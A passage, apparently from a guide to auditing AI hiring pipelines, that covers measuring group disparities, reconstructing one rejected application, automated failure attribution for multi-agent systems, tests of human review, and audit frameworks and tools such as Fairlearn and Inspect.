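The last row has so few cases because only a safe clip can be wrongly flagged. The system flagged two of the 12 safe clips in an unidentified language, and one more or one fewer would have changed the rate by 8 percentage points. Subasi and Chudziak calculate that their test had about an 11 per cent chance of detecting a gap of the size they observed. That chance would reach 80 per cent if the true error rate for this group were 45 to 50 per cent. An auditor who saw only the decisions might report no significant difference between languages, even though the test had little chance of detecting one.

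A removal test didn't help locate the source of the disparity. Without the video frames, the gap in wrongly flagged clips fell to zero, but only because the system flagged every clip. Its accuracy dropped from 95 to 75 per cent. This is a common risk when an auditor removes a module's main source of information, so it's important to check that the system still works before interpreting the result.

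The probe result also doesn't show that MTikGuard judges the languages differently, since a program that has read the text can be expected to tell Vietnamese from English. The text limit is the more useful finding because an engineer can easily change it. But Subasi and Chudziak didn't retrain the system with a higher limit, so they don't know whether the lost text affected any decision. The two gaps also involve different groups. The limit cut the text of Vietnamese clips more than that of English ones, while the largest gap in wrongly flagged clips was between English and unidentified languages.

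The cause of the gap at the text limit is less certain than its location. The researchers attribute the gap to the software splitting Vietnamese into 6.9 per cent more word pieces per character than English, and they say the amount of text was the same. However, their own percentages imply that a typical Vietnamese clip had about a third more word pieces than a typical English one. Splitting explains only a small part of that difference. Most of it probably comes from longer texts, even though the difference in length wasn't statistically significant.

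### An employment agency with missing records

The video researchers could rebuild the system they audited, but the auditor of a hiring process usually has to work with whatever records people kept. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with employers, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy.

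The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst chooses search terms. The analyst then searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, which returns a list of matching profiles. The analyst draws up a shortlist from these profiles, and the employer decides whom to hire.

Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shares like these can make a gap look smaller than a comparison of selection rates would. If everyone else was a man, women's chance of being hired was about 0.93 of men's. That is still close to equal, but the rates at which candidates reached a shortlist were less even:

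| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

For mid-salary and full-time jobs, the ratio falls below 0.8. Galdón-Clavell presents the contrast between these results and the near-equal totals as the study's main contribution. The contrast is a good reason to look beyond the totals, but it doesn't show that a later stage offset a disparity from an earlier one, because the totals cover hiring for all jobs while the low ratios cover shortlisting for some of them. The hiring figures may also be incomplete, since the agency doesn't systematically collect results from employers after it sends a shortlist.

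Another result is easier to tie to a particular stage. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0 per cent of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6 per cent of those shortlisted, which implies that matched women were less than half as likely as matched men to reach the shortlist. Women's share also fell significantly in three other sectors, but rose in healthcare. The falls occurred after matching, which suggests that the analysts' choices caused them, though they could also reflect differences in experience.

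Most of the other stages left too little evidence to test. Nobody recorded the analysts' search terms, their reasons for choosing candidates, or which profiles the platform left out. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but there is no record of whether they did. The vendor didn't tell the agency or the auditor how its matching works. The audit therefore describes risks at all seven stages but measures outcomes at only a few.

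The records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them when preparing the data. Stage-by-stage pass rates can't reveal this gap, because people missing from the records have no pass rate. Galdón-Clavell found it by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics.

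The data also lack candidates' qualifications, skills and work experience. The study argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts rather than candidates decide who is matched to a vacancy. But differences in experience or in the hours people were available could still explain it. About 24 per cent of the records don't include gender. One person can also appear in many records, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The shortlisting gap shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so the ratios describe the whole period better than its final year.

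Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that the study can't separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts, and makes no causal claim about any of them. The author works for the audit firm Eticas and applies its own method. The study also recommends continuous monitoring, which outside evaluators could support, so Eticas may have a commercial interest in that conclusion. That possible conflict of interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but another team should repeat the analysis.

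### From the location of a gap to its cause

Even complete records can point to the wrong module, because each stage affects who reaches the next. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and half of each group are strong candidates. The parser reads all of group A's files. In group B, it reads only those of the 50 strong candidates, who happened to use a simpler layout. The scoring model then passes 80 per cent of strong candidates and 20 per cent of weak ones, whatever their group:

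| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Read by the parser | 100 (50 strong, 50 weak) | 50 (all strong) |
| Passed by the scoring model | 40 strong + 10 weak = 50 | 40 strong |
| Pass rate at scoring | 50% | 80% |
| Pass rate overall | 50% | 40% |

The scoring model seems to favour group B by a ratio of 1.6, although it treats equally strong candidates the same. Correcting this apparent favouritism would widen the overall gap. Comparing people with similar qualifications at each stage reduces the problem, but only if the auditor has reliable information about their qualifications.

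Interactions make it harder to divide responsibility for a gap. In the worked example, 17 more people in group B would have passed the cut-off if the group had passed at group A's rate. Correcting the dates lets 14 more through. Suppose that removing the scoring model's penalty for career breaks, without correcting the dates, lets 8 more through, and that making both changes lets 17 more through. The separate effects add up to 22 because 5 of these people would have passed with either change alone, so they are counted twice.

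The auditor could credit the correct dates with 14 people and the change to the model with the remaining 3, or start with the model and credit it with 8 and the dates with 9. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that Alzahrani also uses, averages each change's contribution over every possible order. Here it assigns 11.5 people to the dates and 5.5 to the model change. This divides the total consistently but doesn't show which vendor was at fault. It's clearer to report the results of each change alone and of both together.

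Other repairs work fully only in combination. In Alzahrani's investment program, correcting two outputs of the same module together improved returns relative to risk, while correcting either one alone did less. Six simulated runs were too few to establish how large the interaction was. The same could happen in the hiring pipeline. If the employer corrected the dates for the scoring model but not for the language model, an applicant might pass the cut-off and then lose the interview because the summary still listed her as out of work. An auditor who tested only the score correction would see no increase in interviews and might wrongly conclude that the dates didn't matter.

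The auditor can test combinations of software modules by rerunning saved applications. To find out how the summary affects real interviews, the employer would have to run an experiment in which recruiters see it for a random half of new applicants. If group B did worse only when recruiters saw the summary, that would be good evidence that the summary contributed to the gap. One job wouldn't provide enough applicants, so the experiment would have to cover many jobs and compare the groups within each one.

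## Reconstructing a contested decision and assigning responsibility

An auditor can't use group comparisons to find out what went wrong in one applicant's case. Suppose a man applies on 14 April 2026 for a warehouse job that requires a forklift licence. He has one and lists it in a sidebar of his résumé. The employer rejects him, and in June he complains. To answer him, the auditor has to reconstruct the decision, rerun as much of it as possible, and find out what would have changed the result.

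### From the complaint to the cause

The auditor retrieves the trace of his application, number 2316. The parser timed out twice and then read only the main column, as it did with application 1047, so the licence field stayed blank. This time staff followed the waiver and typed in the employment dates. The scoring model gave him 48 points, 12 below the cut-off. A recruiter confirmed the rejection after nine seconds without opening the résumé.

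Before relying on this record, the auditor recalculates the hash chain and compares it with the hash the employer sent that night. The auditor also checks the stored résumé against the applicant's own copy and the rejection time against his email. The trace lists parser 5.2, scoring model 3.1 and setting C-18, which sets the cut-off at 60. The employer has since moved to parser 5.3, so testing the live system would test the wrong parser version.

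When rerun on the saved fields, the scoring model gives 48 again. It worked as its vendor designed it, treating a blank field as no licence. The parser's original result is harder to reproduce. The vendor still has version 5.2, but when the auditor submits the résumé, the parser finishes at the first attempt and finds the licence, because the servers are less busy than they were in April. An auditor who looked only at this rerun would wrongly clear the parser.

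In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) measured a similar problem in a simulated environment where software tools fail at random. They saved 24 partly finished runs and restored several copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved files lacked the position in the random number sequence that determined which tools failed. Once they restored that position too, all 24 matched. The final grade never differed, so comparing outcomes alone would have missed the problem.

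An auditor should therefore rerun a case unchanged and compare it with the original record before altering anything. Here the auditor makes parser 5.2 read only the main column, and the licence field comes back blank, as it did in April. The auditor can then change one thing at a time:

| Change | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | Reject |
| Add the licence to the parser's output | 66 | Pass |
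| Restore the old cut-off of 55 | 48 | Reject |
| Make the scoring model ignore licences | 64 | Pass |

Two of these changes would have let him pass, but only one corrects a mistake. The job requires a licence, so the scoring model was right to count it.

Passing the cut-off doesn't guarantee an interview. For the job with 1,000 applicants, recruiters invited 169 of the 438 people who passed, or 39 per cent. The auditor can report that the missing licence kept this man out of the group the recruiter chose from, but not that he would otherwise have got an interview.

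Since the language model's summaries vary, the auditor could generate 50 from the original fields and 50 with the licence added, then count how many in each set describe him as unqualified.

### Who erred, who could have caught it and who answers for it

The parser made the first error. The employee who typed in the dates could have caught it, since they had the résumé open. The recruiter could also have caught it. The employer had no check to stop applications with a blank required field, a simple measure that could have caught the error too.

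Responsibility depends on what people knew and what they had the power to change. The head of recruitment answers for the lost licence, having known that the parser could miss sidebars, kept it in use, and signed a waiver that told staff to correct only the dates. If the parsing vendor had concealed the fault, it would bear much of that responsibility. Leaving the résumé unopened was a separate failure, which broke the rule on human review. Under the audit criteria, the manager responsible for the vacancy answers for that breach. If the recruiter had hundreds of cases to clear that day, the manager must explain that too.

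Researchers who study failures in teams of AI agents disagree about which of these answers to give. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, use a common definition, under which the faulty step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. In the hiring case, that is the parser. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame a later step if it was meant to catch the error and didn't, which here means the recruiter. An auditor who uses software to find the faulty step should know which definition the software uses. Neither definition covers the head of recruitment, who took no part in processing the application.

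### How well software finds the faulty step

A person can read a trace of ten steps, but traces could become much longer if the employer replaced its modules with language-model agents that pass messages to one another. Researchers have therefore developed automated failure attribution, which uses software, usually another language model, to identify the agent and step at fault from the record of a failed run.

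Much of this work starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the agent and step responsible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give the original accuracy for steps as 25.5 per cent on one part of the benchmark and 8.8 per cent on the other. Accuracy has since improved, but it depends heavily on the test:

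| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues: full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues: full record and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Guo and colleagues: natural failures, hand-built team | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues: natural failures, automatically built teams | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Guo and colleagues: deliberately inserted errors, three systems | 59.2–84.0% | 56.6–80.9% |

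The records of Chen and colleagues' 220 failures include each agent's inputs and instructions as well as its outputs, and this extra information raised accuracy more than reruns did. In these tests, the software was also given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, its accuracy with the full record fell to 59.1 per cent for identifying the agent at fault and 26.1 per cent for identifying the step. Hiring audits are closer to this second condition, because an auditor seldom knows whom the employer should have interviewed.

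Guo and colleagues' software estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then checks whether the decision used that information properly, all without being given the correct answers. This separates an agent that introduces an error from one that passes it on or repairs it. Averaged over five sets of failures, the software identified the right agent 66.8 per cent of the time and the right step 57.6 per cent. Identifying which steps were connected gave mixed results, while checking how agents used the information raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. Analysing all 1,228 runs cost about $1.90, so an auditor could afford to run such software on every complaint.

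The high scores for inserted errors come from *Who&When Pro* (2026), a set of 12,326 failed runs. Its developers replayed the start of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the errors that turned success into failure, so the cause of each failure is more certain than if an expert had judged it. But inserted errors can be easy to spot for the wrong reasons. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined two of the systems in *Who&When Pro* with a simple program that read the reasoning at each step separately, and it found 95 to 100 per cent of the errors.

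In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the faulty step. Language models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7 per cent, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. Guo and colleagues tested other systems and removed data fields that revealed the error, but similar clues could still have raised those systems' scores. The results for natural failures are therefore a better guide for auditors.

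A method can also score well by using only a step's position. On Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always picks the last step as the cause was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. In most of those failures the agent gave up, and the labels marked the point where it stopped as the cause. Reruns could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. Before buying such software, an employer should ask how much better it does than always picking the last step.

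### Failures with several defensible causes

There may be no single right answer for the software to find. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently marked every step they considered at fault in 289 runs, and differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One expert might blame an agent for writing code before searching the web, for example, while another might consider that a reasonable start. The researchers conclude that language models seemed bad at this task because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. When they sampled each model several times, its answers matched the range of expert views well.

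Their case against a single label is convincing, and the hiring complaint supports it. Their defence of the models goes too far, because accepting more answers makes a high score easier to get, and an expert's agreement doesn't prove that a step caused the failure. A clear definition may reduce the disagreement. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators a rule for missed checks, and before discussing their answers the annotators reached an agreement score of 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

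It makes sense to treat the software's answers as possible causes and to test each one with a rerun. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a finished transcript can't separate a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. Letting the software run tests also seems to help. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), a language model that could execute code came close to human agreement on whether an agent or its task was to blame for failures in software engineering. Weaker models tended to explain away the agent's errors and attribute the failures to the task.

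The agents involved in a failure can also help find its cause if they don't confer. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked each agent to assess the run and vote privately on what had gone wrong. These votes beat a single outside model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. When the agents saw one another's assessments first, they often converged on the same wrong culprit. People may well do the same, so the auditor should take written accounts from the employer and each vendor before any of them reads the others'.

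### What an auditor can recover without logs

Suppose the employer had lost the trace of application 2316. The applicant would still have his résumé and the rejection email, and the auditor could show that parser 5.2 drops sidebars when it falls back to the main column. But nobody could establish whether this happened on 14 April, or what the recruiter looked at. The auditor would have to report that the cause cannot be determined.

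Text from language models can carry some evidence of which agent wrote it. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, give each agent a secret key that makes some word choices slightly more likely as it writes. An auditor with the keys compares each stretch of the finished text with every key and looks for points where the best match changes. In teams of four to six agents, this method assigned 81.8 to 86.7 per cent of tokens to the agent that wrote them. Two older methods of marking text, which the researchers adapted for comparison, assigned 74.4 to 84.2 per cent correctly.

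It is easier to identify which agent wrote a passage than which agent caused a failure. The researchers also removed all agents' names from transcripts of failed runs and asked a language model which agent was at fault. The model was right in 21.5 to 24.5 per cent of cases with the hidden signals, 0 to 4.2 per cent without them, and 33 to 54 per cent when the names were left in.

The signals must be in place when the agents write, and heavy rewriting weakens them. They would help little in the hiring pipeline, where only one module writes text. They could link a summary to the language model, but they couldn't show that the parser had left out a licence. Nian and colleagues discuss the same method in *Auditable Agents* and accept that it can't replace logging, because it can't check whether anyone broke a rule or repair an altered record.

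### Whether human review was real

The recruiter's nine seconds on application 2316 might have been a lapse or the normal practice. To find out, the auditor examines every rejection in the review queue from January to June:

| Measure | Result | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections the recruiters reversed | 26 of 5,129 (0.5%) | The software may have been right |
| Median time per case | 11 seconds | A long time may only mean that the window stayed open |
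| Full résumé opened before a rejection | 612 of 5,103 (12%) | Opening a file is not the same as reading it |
| Appeals that changed the result | 9 of 60 (15%) | People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal |

The third row shows that the other 4,491 rejections broke the rule on human review. The remaining figures suggest that the review had little effect, but they don't show whether recruiters would notice a mistake.

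Research on hiring gives good reason to doubt that people correct for an AI's bias when they make the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among invented candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Each set contained two white men, two men from one other racial group and an unqualified candidate. HR Dive reports that people chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a moderately biased AI, their choices shifted toward its bias, and with a severely biased one, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations.

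According to Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, people chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7 per cent of the time when the AI favoured those candidates, compared with 50.7 per cent without AI. Wilson and colleagues found that the AI could sway even people who thought its advice was poor. The candidates were invented, so recruiters filling a real vacancy may be more careful. But many employers rely on human review as a safeguard. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without it.

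*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared manual searches, automatic matching and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's alone, and more deliberation made the lists fairer. These findings support giving reviewers time and the original documents, which the invented employer's recruiters rarely used.

With the employer's permission, the auditor can test whether recruiters catch errors by adding 40 test applications to the queue. In each one, the résumé clearly shows a required licence but the extracted fields omit it. If recruiters reverse 4 of the resulting rejections, they catch about 10 per cent of such errors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 24 per cent. The auditor then withdraws the applications and reports the total without naming individual recruiters.

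A second test measures the influence of the software. The auditor draws 200 real rejections at random and gives them to recruiters who haven't seen them. The recruiters get the résumé, score and summary for half of the cases, and only the résumé for the other half. If they would pass 3 of the 100 applicants whose scores they saw and 18 of the other 100, the score and summary are probably swaying them. That result would show that the review is not independent, but it wouldn't prove that all 18 deserved an interview. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) argues for similar scrutiny in government fraud detection, where examiners can rely too heavily on risk scores.

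Appeals need the same checks as the original review. The auditor should find out whether the person who decided each appeal was new to the case, read the original résumé and had the power to reverse the result. The auditor should also check whether the job was still open when the appeal was decided. If the employer had already filled the job in four of the nine successful appeals, those four applicants gained little from winning.

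A successful appeal should also lead the employer to look for other applicants with the same problem. In the forklift case, staff can search the traces for every application in which the parser fell back to the main column while the waiver was in force. Suppose they find 130, read the résumés, and discover that the parser missed a required qualification in 22 of them, although only one of those 22 applicants had complained.

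## Choosing audit frameworks and software

An auditor doesn't have to write every calculation and search from scratch, because hundreds of tools for auditing AI already exist. Most of them help with one part of the work, though, and many assume that the system is a single model. For their study of audit tools, Ojewale and colleagues not only interviewed practitioners but also collected 435 tools and sorted them into seven stages of audit work:

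| Stage | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding harms to investigate | 45 | AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms |
| Setting and managing standards | 194 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Giving auditors controlled access | 13 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Collecting data independently | 43 | Selenium, which operates a web browser |
| Measuring performance | 126 | Fairlearn, which compares results by group |
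| Communicating results | 2 | Facets, which draws charts of data sets |
| Campaigning for change | 14 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

Parts of the study use a smaller count of 390 tools, with 184 for standards and 116 for performance, but the proportions are nearly the same. In that count, only 8 per cent of the tools for standards include code or data. Most are statements of principle, checklists and similar documents, so auditors can use the largest category to help write criteria but not to examine a system. The survey found no tools for cleaning and organising audit data. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a later summary of this research, still describes finding harms and communicating results as neglected.

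The practitioners often built their own software. Some found that adapting an existing tool was more trouble than building one from scratch, and one needed to process data on millions of users every day, which the open-source tools could not handle. Others doubted the methods in popular tools, or wanted guidance on parts of an audit other than fairness. Several also wanted help choosing among tools.

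Choosing a tool by quality is hard because developers seldom publish evidence that their tools work. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools and found that only 36.3 per cent came with any sign that their creators had checked whether people could use them or whether they helped. Even this figure is generous, because a hypothetical case study counted as a check. Most of the tools are for people who design and develop models, and far fewer are for deployers, such as the employer in the hiring example.

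### Frameworks that judge procedures and frameworks that test systems

Kuehnert and colleagues distinguish tools, which provide concrete steps, from frameworks, which set out goals and principles. Some audit frameworks go further beyond principles than others, so it helps to compare the work each one requires and the results the auditor has at the end.

| Framework | What the auditor does | What the auditor produces | What it judges |
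|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit process (Raji and colleagues, 2020) | Defines the scope, maps the people involved, collects documents, runs tests, weighs the risks | Checklist, test results, ranked risks, repair plan, report | One system and how its developers built it |
| Three layers (Mökander and colleagues, 2023) | Examines the provider's governance, then the language model, then each application | Findings at each layer, for use at the next | Procedures at the governance layer, systems at the other two |
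| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Compares an organisation's practice with outcomes listed under govern, map, measure and manage | List of gaps and priorities | Mostly procedures |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Checks that an organisation has a management system for AI and follows it | Certificate or list of failures | Procedures |
| AI Verify (Singapore, 2022) | Checks documents against principles and runs technical tests on a model | Combined report, with no overall pass mark | Both, but the tests cover one model at a time |

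The process in Raji and colleagues' *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* is the most useful plan for the hiring audit. Using a method from engineering, the auditor lists every way a part could fail, the effect of each failure, and how likely and serious it is. For the résumé parser, the auditor would write that it falls back to the main column, that dates and licences go missing, and that no later module checks for them. An auditor who had written this before launch would have predicted the rejections of both the woman and the forklift driver. The process is designed for an auditor who works inside the company that builds the system and finishes before launch. The employer's auditor would therefore need the vendors' agreement for some of the tests, and would have to add the comparison of real outcomes.

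Mökander and colleagues designed their three audit layers for large language models. An auditor would audit the language-model vendor's governance and its model separately, and would treat the employer's summaries as an application. A good report on the model therefore can't replace a test of the summaries. The parser and the scoring model don't clearly fit any layer unless the auditor treats the whole pipeline as the application.

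The NIST framework, which is voluntary and comes from the US standards institute, covers more of the pipeline, including other companies' software and data. Organisations that follow it are expected to evaluate fairness and document the results, but it has no threshold or prescribed test. The employer could therefore meet the fairness item by recording an impact ratio of 0.72. The framework works best as a checklist for forgotten topics.

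ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limitation, but buyers are more likely to overlook it because companies can be certified to the standard. If the certifying body did its work properly, a certificate means that a company assesses risks, assigns responsibilities, reviews its suppliers and corrects problems. It doesn't mean that the company's product is accurate or fair. The scoring vendor could hold a certificate while its model penalised every career break, as long as it had assessed and documented that risk. An employer should also check the certificate's scope, which may be limited to one office or product and exclude the hosted service the employer uses.

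AI Verify comes closest to combining the two kinds of evidence. Its software tests a model for fairness, robustness and explainability on test data the company supplies. The report includes both the test results and the answers about procedures. The scoring vendor could run the software without sharing its model, but like any test on the vendor's own data, it would miss the parser's mistakes.

Catalogues don't always clearly separate procedures from tests. The OECD's *About the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI* divides tools into technical, procedural and educational ones, but puts certification and standards under "technical" along with software that detects bias, so a buyer still has to read what each tool does. Some entries are useful for writing criteria. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* added a data set in October 2026 that links each duty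 in the EU's AI Act to the evidence an auditor would expect. An independent project publishes the data set, so the auditor should check its entries against the Act.

### Libraries that compare groups

The best-known free libraries for comparing groups are Fairlearn (started at Microsoft), AI Fairness 360 (AIF360, started at IBM) and Aequitas (started at the University of Chicago). All three require the data in one table with a row for each decision.

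| Library | What goes in | What comes out | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Decisions, true outcomes and groups; optionally another column, such as the job | Any chosen measure for each group, with differences and ratios | None |
| AIF360 | A table in numbers, with the user naming the privileged and unprivileged groups | Ratios and differences in favourable outcomes, gaps in error rates, measures of individual fairness | 0.8, in its tutorials |
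| Aequitas | Decisions or scores, true outcomes, groups and a reference group | A report of each group's ratio to the reference group | 0.8 to 1.25 |

The last column comes from Watkins and colleagues, who reviewed the libraries' documentation in 2022. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which introduced the IBM library, describes some functions that need only a data set with one outcome and others that compare true labels with predictions. The distinction matters in hiring because true labels for rejected applicants are missing. If the auditor enters recruiters' past choices instead, any of the three libraries will calculate a true-positive rate that measures only agreement with those recruiters.

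*Fairmetrics* (2025) describes an alternative, a small package for the programming language R that adds confidence intervals to differences and ratios between groups. It depends on no other packages, whereas one competing package depends on 141, so it is easier to approve for a secure room where auditors can't download software.

Another library with almost the same name, FairMetrics, runs in Python and handles decisions with more than two possible outcomes. Suppose a module sorts applicants into "invite", "hold" and "reject". It invites 30 per cent of each group, but rejects 30 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B, and holds the rest. A test that compares only invitation rates would show no difference between the groups. Grazioso et al. (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, built the library partly to measure what an analyst loses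 by reducing such outcomes to yes or no.

Before relying on any of these, the auditor should check when its maintainers last released a version and whether they answer bug reports. Watkins and colleagues counted about 392,000 downloads of Fairlearn, 179,000 of AIF360 and 84,000 of Aequitas by February 2022, but these figures don't show whether anyone is fixing errors now. All three show some signs of continued support or use. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, took on AIF360, and Aequitas has grown into a larger package called Aequitas Flow. In November 2026 the OECD catalogue added a new bias-auditing tool for beginners that runs on Fairlearn. One practitioner whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed suggested giving audit tools an expiry date. A simpler precaution is to test the library on a small table for which the correct result is known, and to put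 its version number in the audit report.

### The hiring pipeline in Fairlearn

Suppose the scoring vendor gives the auditor a table of everyone who received a score for the job with 1,000 applicants, with columns for the group and for whether the person passed the cut-off (1 or 0). These lines of Python compare the groups:

```python
import pandas as pd
from fairlearn.metrics import MetricFrame, selection_rate

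table = pd.read_csv("scored_applicants.csv")
result = MetricFrame(
    metrics=selection_rate,
    y_true=table["passed"],
    y_pred=table["passed"],
    sensitive_features=table["group"],
)
print(result.by_group, result.ratio(), result.difference())
```

The column "passed" appears twice because Fairlearn requires a column of true outcomes even for a measure that ignores them. To test the whole pipeline, the auditor replaces the file with the employer's list of all applicants and "passed" with "invited". The two runs give:

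| Table | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored applicants, passed the cut-off | 285 of 570 (50%) | 153 of 340 (45%) | 0.90 | 5 points |
| All applicants, invited to interview | 114 of 600 (19%) | 55 of 400 (13.75%) | 0.72 | 5.25 points |

Both calculations are correct, but the vendor's table omits the 90 people whose files the parser couldn't read, 60 of them from group B. It also doesn't include the recruiter's choice. Fairlearn can't detect missing rows, so the auditor has to compare the number of rows with the number of uploads.

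It also matters whether a tool compares groups by ratio or by difference. The whole pipeline does much worse than the scoring model by ratio, but about the same by difference. The new tool in the OECD catalogue reports each group's approval rate and the difference, so a beginner might conclude from it that the earlier and later stages added no disparity. The tool also runs in Google Colab, an online service, so an employer that used it for real applicants would upload the applicants' group data to Google's servers.

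Even with a complete table, the auditor has to compare the parser's fields with the résumés to find errors in the data behind a decision, such as the missing job in the woman's case.

Adding the job as a "control feature" makes Fairlearn calculate a separate ratio for each job, so pooled results don't hide a gap. Blank answers about group membership need more care. In the earlier example, where the ratio for women was 0.8, the employer interviewed 15 per cent of the people who left the question blank. If the auditor labels these people "unknown", Fairlearn treats them as a third group and divides their rate by the men's 25 per cent, which gives 0.6. The auditor should therefore check each group's rate before quoting a single ratio.

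Fairlearn takes one table at a time, but it can help audit a pipeline of several stages. Once the auditor has joined the modules' records by application number, the same code can run once for each stage. The joining is most of the work, and Fairlearn doesn't do it.

### Tools for the language-model summaries

A selection rate can't show whether a summary is accurate, so the auditor needs different software for the language model. Three free programs approach the task in different ways:

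| Program | What goes in | What comes out | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect (UK AI Security Institute, 2024) | Test cases, a way to run the model, and a rule for scoring the answers | Scores and a log of every message and tool call | One model, an agent, or several modules if the auditor connects them |
| Project Moonshot (AI Verify Foundation, 2024) | A connection to a model or application, with ready-made or custom tests | Scores and a report; results of attempted attacks | One model or a finished application |
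| Petri (Anthropic, 2025) | A plain-language description of a situation to explore | Conversations, with scores from another model | One model, with simulated users and tools |

Inspect suits the hiring summaries best because the auditor can write the exact test. The auditor could prepare 200 invented résumés, half with a career break that has ended, and run prompt 9 on the fields that the parser extracts from them. A scoring rule would then check whether each summary gives the right employment status. The result depends heavily on where the right answers come from. For application 1047, the model wrote "Out of work since June 2023", which matched the parser's fields. This summary would pass if the auditor used those fields as the answer key, but fail if the auditor used the original résumé. The auditor could then see in the log that the mistake was already in the input.

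Project Moonshot needs less programming and can test an application through the same connection its users have. Its ready-made tests cover general problems such as offensive language, so the auditor would have to add test cases to learn much about how the application treats career breaks. It would be a reasonable first check for an employer without programmers.

In Petri, one language model plays the people and software around the model under test, and another judges the conversations. It would be of limited use for the present pipeline, since the summary module writes one text and never holds a conversation. It would be more useful if the employer gave recruiters a chat assistant. The auditor could then use Petri to test what happens when a recruiter keeps asking for an applicant's age, and might discover behaviour that nobody had thought to test. The number of bad conversations would not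 estimate how often such behaviour occurs in real use, because Petri is designed to provoke it. The model acting as judge can also be wrong, so a person has to read the conversations that support a finding.

These programs change quickly, and the models they use as judges also change. An auditor should save the version of the program, the tests, the model under test and the judge. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a better score came from a better summary or from a more lenient judge.

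### Tools that follow data through a pipeline

Data-lineage software records which data each process read and what it produced. OpenLineage is an open standard for these records. Each process sends messages when it starts and finishes, and a companion program, Marquez, collects them and draws a map of the tables and processes. The map can show that the scoring model read the parser's table rather than the corrected dates that staff had typed in. It covers several stages, but it usually describes whole tables rather than individual people, so it can't replace a trace. For example, it wouldn't show that the parser had used its fallback on application 1047.

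The research tool mlinspect goes further for data preparation written in Python. It tracks rows through the code and calculates how each group's share changes after each step, even if a step removes the group column. On the hiring figures, this calculation would show group B's share falling from 40 per cent of applicants to 37.4 per cent after parsing, 34.9 per cent after the cut-off and 32.5 per cent of those invited. But mlinspect can only follow steps inside the code it runs, so it could not trace the hiring pipeline, where each step happens on a different company's servers and a person carries out one of them. The scoring vendor could use mlinspect to examine how its training data was prepared, which is closer to the tool's purpose.

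Like the fairness libraries, research software can stop working when the packages it depends on change. The employer should not build a permanent check on a research prototype unless someone on its staff can maintain the prototype.

### How people misuse fairness tools

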